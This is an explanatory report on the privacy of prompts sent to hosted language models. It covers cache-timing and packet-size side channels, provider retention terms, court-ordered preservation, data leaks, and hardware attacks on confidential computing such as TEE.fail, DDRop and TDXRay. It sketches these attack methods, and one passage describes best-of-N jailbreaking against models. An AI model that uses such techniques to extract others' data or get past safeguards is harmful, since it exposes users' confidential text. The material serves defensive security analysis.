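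On an idle server, the answer to the second request took about 153 milliseconds in the first case and just over 300 in the second. Sun and Xiao score the attack by its "advantage", the chance that it answers "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance that it does so when the text is not. A perfect attack scores 1 and guessing scores 0. This attack scored at least 0.985, even for a text of 16 tokens. A more elaborate version scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more while the server handled recorded traffic from real users at up to half its capacity.

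Delaying the answer to the guess makes no difference, since the attacker never looks at it. Adding random delays to every answer helps only if they are very long. According to Sun and Xiao, Addagada's simulated attack failed under random noise of around 20 milliseconds, but Sun and Xiao's own attack still scored above 0.98 on texts of 1,024 tokens or more. They also tested CacheSolidarity, with its protection always on, and recognized the first reuse of a text with an advantage of 0.98. The marks CacheSolidarity leaves on reused text revealed almost as much information.

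They then prove that any customer can gain from other people's cached text only through something that customer can observe, such as a faster answer or a smaller bill. If sharing the cache changes nothing the customer observes, the gain is zero. If the provider tolerates a small leak, the gain is at most roughly the size of the leak multiplied by the number of other customers who sent the text.

The proof is valid, since its central step is nearly a definition. But the result is less restrictive than it sounds, because the proof treats every text as a secret, including the public instructions of a popular coding agent. A provider that shares only those instructions reveals that somebody is using the agent, which most people would already assume. Sun and Xiao would call this a choice to leak, but it is harmless, and *KeyPooling*, which both of them also worked on, recommends it.

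The limit is also loosest where sharing saves the most. If 10,000 customers send the same instructions, the provider can get the full gain while leaking one part in 10,000. A provider might therefore share a text only after a large, secret number of accounts have sent it. Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can send the text from many of their own accounts until the provider starts sharing it, then watch for the victim's next request. This approach therefore depends on accounts being hard to get.

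The attack depends on more conditions than the proof does. The attacker has to send a burst of requests, about 50 for a text of 1,024 tokens, and other customers' requests should not interfere for a period of less than a tenth of a second. Sun and Xiao tested one to four copies of an engine on their own machines and did not test a commercial service. Sending requests to copies at random also makes the attack harder. With four copies, a single attempt was little better than guessing.

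At up to half of capacity, the cautious version of the attack wrongly identified a text as cached in only one of 782 trials. But an attacker who tries thousands of unlikely texts will still get some false positives. If one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, these results mean that the chance of a positive result being correct could be as low as 14 percent.

Sun and Xiao describe a way to hide cache hits completely. The engine would hold every answer until it would have been ready without sharing. Customers would then gain nothing, and the provider would save only some idle processor time. Because the provider cannot know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it would also have to add a short delay to every step that might contain a hit. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that don't trust each other, with the gateway or the company identifying those groups to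 the provider.

### What an eavesdropper can see

Eavesdroppers don't need an account. An internet company, a government or whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi can record encrypted packets as they pass.

Encryption hides a message's content but adds only a fixed amount to its length. Chatbots send their answers as the model produces them, often with one token per packet, and when they do, the packet sizes reveal the length of every token. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) recount in *Whisper Leak* how Roy Weiss and colleagues exploited this in 2024, using a language model trained to suggest sentences that fit a series of token lengths, such as 4, 5, 3, 1 and 6. Cloudflare responded within weeks by adding a string of random length to each piece of text.

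McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft had an easier goal, which was to detect only whether a conversation was about a particular topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with about 11,700 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained programs to tell the two groups apart by packet size and timing, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

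For most models the separation was close to perfect, usually from packet sizes alone. On a scale where 100 is perfect and about 50 is guessing, 12 of the 28 models scored above 98. Google's models scored 82 to 84 and Amazon's 71 to 78. Google's models send many tokens at once, which probably lowers their scores.

McDonald and Bar Or projected how well surveillance would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. They report that for 17 models, an observer could identify between 5 and 20 percent of these conversations with no false alarms.

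The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The reported figures imply that the test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, because for several models the precision drops straight from 100 percent to 10.5 percent, as it would after one false alarm among that many. A program with no false alarms in 2,300 questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. In 10,000 conversations, it would then wrongly flag about ten. If it had a 20 percent chance of catching the one real case, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each correct detection. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

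Even so, a government may not mind many false alarms if a flag only leads to closer watching. It can also wait until the same person has triggered several flags. The programs improved steadily with more training data, and McDonald and Bar Or did not test longer conversations, which would give an observer more data. But they tested only one topic, and real traffic is much more varied than their questions.

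### Padding, batching and false packets

Providers can make packet sizes less informative by adding random padding, sending several tokens together, or mixing in false packets. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 | 92.9 | Somewhat larger packets |
| Five tokens at a time | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text appears in bursts |
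| False packets | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. But some models that already group tokens this way did badly in the main test, so a provider needs to check its own service.

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never answered. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding. McDonald and Bar Or judge the remaining risk probably no longer practical, which seems optimistic. In their main test, the same model on Microsoft's servers scored 93.4 with no padding, and the observer could still find 5 percent of the target conversations without a false alarm. Padding also doesn't change the timing.

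*NetEcho* (2025) catalogues six kinds of trace, including the number of tokens that arrive together and their combined length, in streamed answers under seven common set-ups. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that a defence has to reshape the traffic as a whole, because sizes, pauses and bursts all carry related information. It also reports that rewording prompts reduced an observer's ability to tell which model someone was using from 93.2 to 69.5 percent.

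Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would give strong protection, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the answers down. Customers whose software doesn't need to show text as it arrives can turn streaming off instead, which uses less bandwidth. An eavesdropper then sees only the total size and total time of each answer, though even these reveal a little. In a translation service, for example, the time can suggest the language, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

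## What providers keep of prompts and outputs, and who can obtain them

The provider has the text of a prompt, while outsiders have to guess at it from delays and packet sizes. The provider's staff, a hacker or a court can obtain that text for as long as the provider keeps it. Business terms usually promise deletion within a month or two, and some customers negotiate immediate deletion. Both promises have exceptions, and under some of them the provider keeps the text for years.

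### Where the text goes after the answer

When the insurer sends its claims to a model, OpenAI and Google can keep the KV cache after returning the answer, for up to 24 hours. On some Gemini models, Google also moves the cache to disk when memory runs out, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google encrypts the disk copy. Disk storage is on by default, but customers can turn it off.

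The provider's operational logs need only counts and times, but a careless provider may log the text as well.

To catch misuse, providers run classifiers, programs that label text as harmless or suspicious. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, answers and the classifiers' results. Employees can read parts of such logs. Google's *Additional usage policies*, for example, allow authorized staff to read text that the classifiers have flagged and correct its label.

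Other copies exist because the customer's own program uses features that store data, sometimes without the developer noticing. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its two main interfaces for chat models, stores each answer for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Its Conversations feature keeps everything until somebody deletes it. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, logging is on by default for the standard Gemini interface in projects created since October 26, 2026. These logs are for the customer's own use and last up to 55 days.

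Some copies leave the provider. If the model uses an outside tool, such as a company's booking system, the tool's operator receives part of the conversation and applies its own rules on storage. OpenAI also uses subcontractors, including Cloudflare, which decrypts incoming requests for customers who want OpenAI to process their data in the United States or Europe.

Training is one of the less likely uses of a paying business's text, though it is probably the one customers fear most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rule it out unless the customer agrees. But Google offers developers up to 50 percent off the price of several Gemini models if they let it train on their data, and a programmer trying to save money could accept without asking the people whose claims are in the prompts.

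### The terms in late 2026

The table shows what happens to a paying customer's prompts and outputs if the customer hasn't negotiated special terms, and which customers can get zero data retention. The Anthropic terms come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the Amazon Bedrock terms from AWS's *Data retention*.

| Service | Kept by default | Used for training | Who can get zero retention |
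|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic API | Text, up to 30 days; up to two years if flagged as a violation | Only with permission | Customers Anthropic approves, with special rules for its strongest models |
| Gemini API, Google's service for developers | Text, 55 days | Only if the customer shares it | Projects Google approves |
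| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Only with permission | Customers with a signed master agreement who also avoid features that store text |
| Amazon Bedrock | Between nothing and all text for 30 days, depending on the model | No | Anyone, unless the model requires retention; then by application |

Providers can keep different records of the same model's use, depending on where the customer buys it. OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of its API by default. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days. Google Cloud keeps every prompt and output for up to 30 days if the model belongs to a class it calls "Advanced AI". Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* lists OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models in that class.

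Open-weight models come with fewer data-retention conditions. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention it applies to OpenAI's closed models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can hardly make every host keep records on its behalf. Fireworks, which hosts mainly open-weight models, promised in its 2025 documentation not to store prompts or answers for those models unless the customer opted in. However, its Responses API, which is similar to OpenAI's, kept conversations for 30 days by default.

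Customers can't always tell from the documentation which rule applies. Google Cloud tells customers of Claude Fable 5 that they must allow it to share their prompts with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells them that the stored text stays in Google's environment. One of these descriptions is probably out of date, so a hospital that needs to know which one applies should get the answer in writing.

### What "zero data retention" leaves out

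Zero data retention usually means that the provider does not write prompts and outputs to persistent storage after responding. Anthropic approves each organization for it separately, so a subsidiary with its own account doesn't inherit its parent's agreement.

The agreement also covers only certain features. Anthropic does not store a PDF that the insurer puts directly into a message to Claude, but if the insurer uploads the same PDF through the Files API, Anthropic keeps it until it expires or somebody deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists many such differences. For example, Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and data from the tool that lets Claude run code for up to 30. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block these features, so a developer can use one that the agreement doesn't cover without seeing an error. Customers under Anthropic's separate arrangement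 for American health data do see an error.

If a customer sets its AWS account to zero retention and then calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock rejects the request. An administrator can also prevent everyone else in the company from changing the setting. But adding "store=false" to a request only turns off stored answers, and AWS may still keep a copy for safety checks that the customer cannot retrieve.

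When a developer connects Gemini to Google Search, no setting stops Google from storing some of the data. Through the Gemini API, Google stores the prompt, its context and the answer for 30 days. On Google Cloud, it stores the search queries and some context for up to three days.

Flagged text is the most important exception because it can be kept longest. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years, and it says it also keeps the classifiers' results. For ordinary business customers, it may keep a flagged chat's safety scores for seven years. A score can show that a company's account sent something suspicious, though it does not reveal the text itself.

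OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. The company keeps images and files that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can check them, since the law requires it to report such material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if doing so is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read what its classifiers flag.

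### The New York Times and the order to stop deleting

Providers' promises to delete data also have an exception for legal obligations, which a lawsuit triggered in 2025 for most of OpenAI's customers. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence that the model reproduced its articles, and feared that users who had used ChatGPT to get those articles would delete their conversations.

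On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities. API customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their text. OpenAI moved the preserved data to a separate system and said only a small legal and security team could open it.

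OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on September 26, 2025, as the court confirmed in October, and the company went back to its normal deletion schedule. The data it had already saved remained available for the case.

In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The sample came from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and included none from business or API customers. OpenAI had kept these conversations anyway, so the sample did not depend on the preservation order.

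OpenAI did not break its contracts by obeying the judge's order, because its terms allow longer storage where the law requires it. But a small firm using the API on standard terms had its text held for months because of a lawsuit in which it had no part. Customers whose text OpenAI had never stored avoided this risk, because there was nothing for a judge to order kept.

### DeepSeek and 302.ai

Outsiders can also obtain stored text without a court order. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anyone could open over the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text. Visitors could also run commands on the database and might have gained further access to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Nobody has established publicly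 whether others had found it first.

Customers tend to think of operational logs like these as harmless counts and times. The entries went back only to January 6, a little over three weeks, so a 30-day deletion rule would have removed none of them.

The 302.ai exposure was larger, and many of the people affected may never have heard of the company, which resells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that one of the company's online storage folders was open to the public. The folder contained 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). More than 144,000 of the files were chat logs showing the prompt, the answer, the time and the model used. Some included home addresses and dates of birth. More than 26,000 other files were archives containing conversation summaries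 and the files attached to the conversations.

Cybernews could not determine why the folder was open but thought it was probably an accident. It found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, and 302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted it. The logs included conversations from a sex-doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users had presumably not chosen 302.ai or the model.

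A zero-retention agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic would not have helped these people, because it binds the model's developer and not a reseller that makes its own copies. In both leaks, a company stored conversations where anyone could reach them, so nobody needed to attack a model or the barriers between tenants.

### Deleting prompts or detecting misuse

Although these leaks are a good reason to store nothing, Anthropic decided in June 2026 that storing nothing was too dangerous for its strongest models. Since the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it has required their prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, wherever customers buy the models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models under this rule, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements companies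 had already negotiated.

The best argument for Anthropic's rule is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request until one succeeds. A spying campaign might likewise divide its work into innocent-looking tasks across several accounts. A classifier that checks each request separately, with no record of earlier ones, has little chance of detecting the pattern. Stored traffic can also help reveal attempts to copy the model by querying it on a large scale.

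Customers have an interest in this too. Anthropic has seen criminals use credentials stolen from enterprise customers. A single request rarely reveals the theft, but a week of traffic may show that use of the account has suddenly changed.

The best argument against the rule is that it creates a store of confidential text about people who have done nothing wrong. Lawyers, banks and hospitals have secrecy obligations, and a promise to delete text after 30 days doesn't protect it from a breach or court order on day 20. Attackers can also avoid provider monitoring by running open-weight models themselves. The rule may therefore burden honest customers more than skilled attackers, although it still prevents those attackers from using the strongest models unmonitored.

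By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when the safety systems flag it, and they cannot alter the record of their access. These limits reduce the risk of employees reading conversations out of curiosity, but they do little to prevent courts from obtaining the text.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that AWS launched the data-sharing setting in the same minute as the models, without warning customers' security teams. AWS recorded changes to the setting under a different name from other Bedrock activity, so customers' existing alerts could miss them. AWS has since stopped sharing that data with Anthropic and reviews it itself where the model requires review.

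OpenAI and Anthropic have since arrived at similar compromises. OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing, and Anthropic calls its own Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. In the version that gives the customer most control, the process works roughly like this:

1. The prompts and answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer controls the encryption keys.
2. The provider's automated software examines the stored text for patterns that extend over many requests.
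3. If it finds something, it alerts the customer. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, without the text.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, and can choose to share the text if they want to appeal against a decision.

Banks and other regulated companies had asked for this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers took part in the design. Many could not let outsiders review legally privileged or otherwise restricted material, but had their own trained staff who were allowed to see it. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for the storage and lose some features, including batch jobs.

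This is a real improvement, but it only moves the stored text. A court can order the bank to produce the logs, and the bank can leave its storage folder open, as 302.ai did. The provider's software must also read the text to analyse it, so the customer has to trust that the software sends back only the alert, unless the hardware can prove it.

Neither company's announcement gives figures on how many attacks 30 days of storage would catch that checks on single requests miss. The need for storage is plausible, but without those figures outsiders cannot weigh it against the loss of privacy. Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until its new system was ready, so it apparently considers the risk from well-known companies tolerable for a few months. On Bedrock, that exemption runs until December 31, 2026. A small company without that bargaining power has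 to accept ordinary retention or use a weaker model.

### Where European law changes the outcome

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when prompts contain information about identifiable people. It distinguishes the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, from the processor, who handles it on the controller's behalf. If a European insurer sends claims to a model, the insurer is normally the controller and the provider is the processor.

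The insurer therefore cannot leave responsibility with the provider. It needs a legal basis for sending each kind of data, must tell the people whose data it sends, and may not keep the data longer than necessary. If a claimant has the right to have their data deleted, the insurer must make sure the provider deletes it too. That is hard to guarantee when the provider may keep a flagged conversation for two years.

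The provider may use the data only on the insurer's documented instructions. It needs the insurer's authorization before bringing in another processor, and under a general authorization it must announce the change so that the insurer can object. These requirements are why Anthropic's retention rule caused so much work in June, including, according to InfoQ, amended contracts, new lists of subcontractors and a review of the legal basis for each use. If a provider decides for itself how to use the text, it can legally count as a controller, with its own duties toward the people in the prompts.

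The data processor depends on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic is the processor for its own API and for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry service. AWS is the processor for Claude on Bedrock, so an insurer using Bedrock has to ask AWS about deletion.

The GDPR also requires a provider acting as a processor to tell its customer, the controller, about a personal data breach without undue delay. The customer generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Cloudflare's status message during the Workers AI leak would not have met the provider's duty to a European customer whose personal data had leaked.

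European law gives much less protection against an American court. When the service ends, a processor must delete or return the data unless the law of the EU or a member state requires it to keep a copy, and a foreign court order does not by itself count as such a law. Yet Wang's order expressly covered data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete, and a company facing such a conflict has to disobey either the court or the privacy law.

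Storing text in Europe does not fully solve this problem. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland sign with OpenAI's Irish company. They can also have their text stored and processed in Europe, for 10 percent more on newer models, if OpenAI approves them for one of its stricter retention settings. But Chris Farris of Securosis warned in June that American authorities could obtain the text Anthropic retained by using the US CLOUD Act, which lets them demand data that American companies hold abroad. The stricter retention setting is therefore likely to matter more to a European customer than the server's location.

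## Can hardware prove that the provider cannot read the prompts?

Hardware can prove this only partly. A chip can prove to a customer that a particular program is running in an area of the machine that the provider's administrators cannot read. That proof gives little assurance if somebody has tampered with the machine or if the program has a flaw that lets an intruder in. Researchers demonstrated such tampering several times in 2025 and 2026, and an intruder got in through such a flaw at NEAR AI in November 2026.

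### How a confidential request works

Suppose the insurer wants to send claims to an open-weight model without letting the provider read them. Many services of this kind combine NVIDIA's GPUs with processors from Intel or AMD. Intel calls its protection TDX, and AMD calls its own SEV-SNP. Details vary, but a request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, so an administrator who looks at the memory sees scrambled data.
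2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, which shuts the rest of the host out of its memory. As *C8s* (2026) explains, this mode requires a processor that also supports confidential computing.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. If the model is spread over several GPUs, recent systems encrypt the links between those too.
4. While loading the virtual machine, the processor measures it, which means computing a fingerprint of the software. Any change to the measured software changes the fingerprint.
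5. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The GPU signs a report about itself. Together these are the attestation.
6. The insurer's program checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved. For the GPU, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), the checker reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and fetches NVIDIA's reference values for them.
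7. If everything matches, the insurer's program sends the claim, encrypted with a key that only the protected virtual machine can use. A company that wants to protect its model's weights can do much the same, with a key server that releases the key to the weights only after a successful check.

The provider's gateway then passes on text it cannot decrypt. Inside the protected virtual machine, the serving engine can still batch the insurer's request with other customers' requests, which keeps the price down. But the hardware protects the engine as a whole and does not separate the customers inside it from one another. If the engine mixes up two customers' cache pages, as Cloudflare's did, it will return one customer's text to the other, just as it would in an ordinary virtual machine.

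### What the customer still has to trust

The insurer no longer has to trust every administrator with a login, but it still has to trust the companies that made the processor and the GPU, and their firmware. That firmware includes the TDX module, the Intel program that manages protected virtual machines. In a review of version 1.5 of the module, Google notes that earlier reviews by Google, Intel and Microsoft each found several vulnerabilities in TDX. The companies looked for flaws and published what they found, which is a reason for some confidence, but there are probably more vulnerabilities.

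A fingerprint is only a long number, so somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the fingerprints match. Most insurers will leave this to the provider, an auditor or volunteers. They will need a new review whenever the provider updates the software, which can be every few weeks for a serving engine.

The attestation report also has to come from the machine that receives the prompt. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for internet connections. An attacker can let the customer check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one, so the customer encrypts its data for the wrong machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to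 the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Private Processing, Meta's system for AI requests from WhatsApp.

### Apple, Google and the NVIDIA-based services

Of these services, Apple's Private Cloud Compute has the strictest published promises. Apple's five requirements for it range from deleting personal data to letting outsiders verify the software. The first also requires that nobody but the user have access to the data, "not even during active processing".

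Apple originally met these requirements with its own chips in its own buildings. The newer version in Google's data centres uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip called Titan. Google runs the machines, but Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple also records every Google machine in the service in a ledger that it can add to but not delete from. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

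Google's Private AI Compute has similar aims but runs the models on TPUs, Google's own AI processors. Google says the TPU platform has properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment), a hardware-protected area. Only attested programs run on these machines, which Google says administrators cannot get into.

Google hired NCC Group to review the system, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. According to The Hacker News (2025), they found that under certain conditions, timing could reveal who had sent a request, despite a relay meant to hide users' IP addresses. Google rated the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group (2025) left one part out of its review, the platform based on AMD's SEV-SNP. That omission matters because researchers have since broken SEV-SNP repeatedly.

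| Service | Who runs the machines | Main hardware | How outsiders can check the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, original version | Apple | Apple's chips | Published programs and research access |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google, with Apple's software | Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips | Apple promises the same access |
| Private AI Compute | Google | TPUs, with AMD processors for some tasks | An outside audit at launch, with more inspection planned |
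| NEAR AI | NEAR AI | Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Public code and configurations |

Google makes the TPU, writes the software and owns the building, so a user of Private AI Compute depends heavily on one company. A user of Apple's original service does too, though Apple partly compensates by letting outsiders inspect much more. The NVIDIA-based services spread trust across several companies, which makes collusion harder, but a serious flaw in any one company's product can still break the protection.

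### What the protection costs in speed

Estimates of the slowdown vary widely, even for the same GPU.

| Tests | GPU | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4 to 8 percent |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | 15.0 percent with a small model, 17.5 percent with a larger one |
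| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1 to 3 percent when well configured, 30 to 40 percent with standard software |

Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla and its advertising company Anonym, report larger losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference by the slower speed, while the percentages in the table are relative to the normal speed. Time to first token rose by 21.8 percent for the small model and 27.8 percent for the larger one. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues advise operators to start by planning for 15 to 25 percent more capacity.

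The B200 tests help explain the spread. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic but slows down communication, because the processor has to encrypt each instruction it sends to the GPU. Sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simulated decode step with about 181 instructions, confidential mode raised the total time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the program recorded all the instructions in advance and submitted them together, the total rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds.

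Much of the slowdown therefore depends on how well the provider sets up its serving engine. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and have an interest in a low figure, but their test was fair because they changed only the confidential settings between paired runs on one machine. Some slowdown remains however good the software is. Encrypting traffic between GPUs made training on eight of them 10 to 13 percent slower.

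Even with a loss of 17 percent, a customer too small to fill a machine can keep its data confidential from the provider much more cheaply this way than by renting a whole GPU.

### Reading protected memory with a $1,000 device

Protected virtual machines keep most of their data in memory modules, which plug into the server's main board, and the processor encrypts everything it writes there. In 2025, researchers got around this encryption by putting a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

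Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a $50 device. The device behaves normally until someone flips a switch, then redirects the processor to memory locations the attacker chooses (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works on AMD's SEV-SNP and on SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, but only with DDR4 memory, which newer servers have replaced with DDR5.

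In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University made public TEE.fail, which extended this kind of attack to DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

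The attack exploits a shortcut in the encryption. Intel and AMD wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory, so they chose a method that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An eavesdropper can't decrypt a value but can recognize it when it reappears at that address.

That is enough to steal the key that an Intel processor uses to prove it is genuine. To sign something, the processor's software works through a secret number piece by piece, looking up a table entry for each piece. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of every entry as the software filled the table, then watched which entries it fetched. This revealed the secret number, which let them work out the key from a single signature. The processor had all of Intel's updates.

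Someone with this key can sign a false report that a protected machine is running any software they choose, while an ordinary machine runs something else. Chuang and colleagues forged Intel's reports this way. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own, so a chat application running with no protection passed both checks. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

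### Why "out of scope" is a weak answer here

Intel's short security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. Both companies had documented this limit before the attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot update existing processors to change their memory encryption.

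The vendors' position is reasonable if the customer is worried about a remote hacker or a hostile tenant on the same server, since neither can physically tamper with the machine. But the insurer bought confidential computing because it did not want to trust the provider, and the provider owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the operating system. It already has all the access that TEE.fail requires. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

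A large cloud company would take a serious legal and commercial risk by tampering with its own servers, and it would have to stop the technicians involved from disclosing it. Physical attacks are more worrying when the provider is a small company in an unknown building, or when a government can order the provider to cooperate. KU Leuven (2025) named maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways to gain physical access to a server's main board.

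A stolen key can also endanger customers of other, honest providers. A thief can buy a server, extract its key and use it to sign false reports anywhere. The thief must still get customers' prompts sent to the false machine, which a diversion attack of the kind Sardar's team studied might do.

Customers can reduce this danger by accepting reports only from processors known to be in a secure building. Some blockchain services started doing this after TEE.fail. Apple's ledger of Google's machines should have a similar effect, since a key from a processor outside the ledger would not be enough.

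### DDRop

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a device that interferes with DDR5 memory at full speed. The parts cost $159. An attacker needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, to insert the device, and can do everything else through software.

In DDRop, the device corrupts the processor's write commands so that the memory module discards them, then blocks the module's error messages. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. The processor can't detect that the data is out of date, because neither Intel nor AMD checks whether encrypted memory holds the latest version.

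On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to take over a table that determines which memory each protected virtual machine may use. They first put chosen data in an area of memory, then had the TDX module set up a new table there. The device dropped the writes that would have filled the table with blank entries, so the table contained the researchers' entries instead, which gave their virtual machine access to any address.

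An attacker could then turn on a victim's debugging mode, copy its memory as plain text and put everything back, so that its attestation showed nothing unusual. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success. The attack works only in TDX's default mode, and an optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents it.

The optional mode does not stop the researchers' other attack, which forges a fingerprint. They started a virtual machine with a back door and replaced its fingerprint with that of an approved one, and Intel's firmware signed the false report. This attack would be more useful to a dishonest provider, which would not need to break into the insurer's virtual machine. The insurer would check the one with the back door, see an approved fingerprint and send it the claims.

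De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access by law enforcement as one way an attacker might reach a server. Confidential computing therefore protects prompts if the provider is ordered to hand over records, but it might not if the provider is ordered to install a device on the server.

### Attacks that need no physical access

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) recovers prompts without any device. It assumes only that the attacker controls the host's software, which TDX is meant to withstand. The attack takes place before the model starts work, while the processor converts the prompt into token numbers by looking up each piece of text in a large table in memory. The host can't read the table, but it can temporarily block parts of the virtual machine's memory and see which part the virtual machine tries to access next. It can also test which data the processor has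 just used. Because each piece of text has its own place in the table, the order of the lookups reveals the prompt.

The attacker first has to locate every entry in the table by sending their own prompts, which took about six hours. After that, one observation per prompt was enough. The researchers tested 500 short questions on each of two small models and used another language model to clean up the results. They recovered 287 questions exactly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3. Most of the other reconstructions contained only small errors.

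Confidential mode on the GPU does not prevent the attack, because the lookup happens on the main processor. But the test was easier than a real attack would be, because the victim ran a simple engine, llama.cpp, on a single processor core and handled one prompt at a time. On a busy server, lookups for many customers' prompts would overlap, making it harder to get the clean recording the attack depends on.

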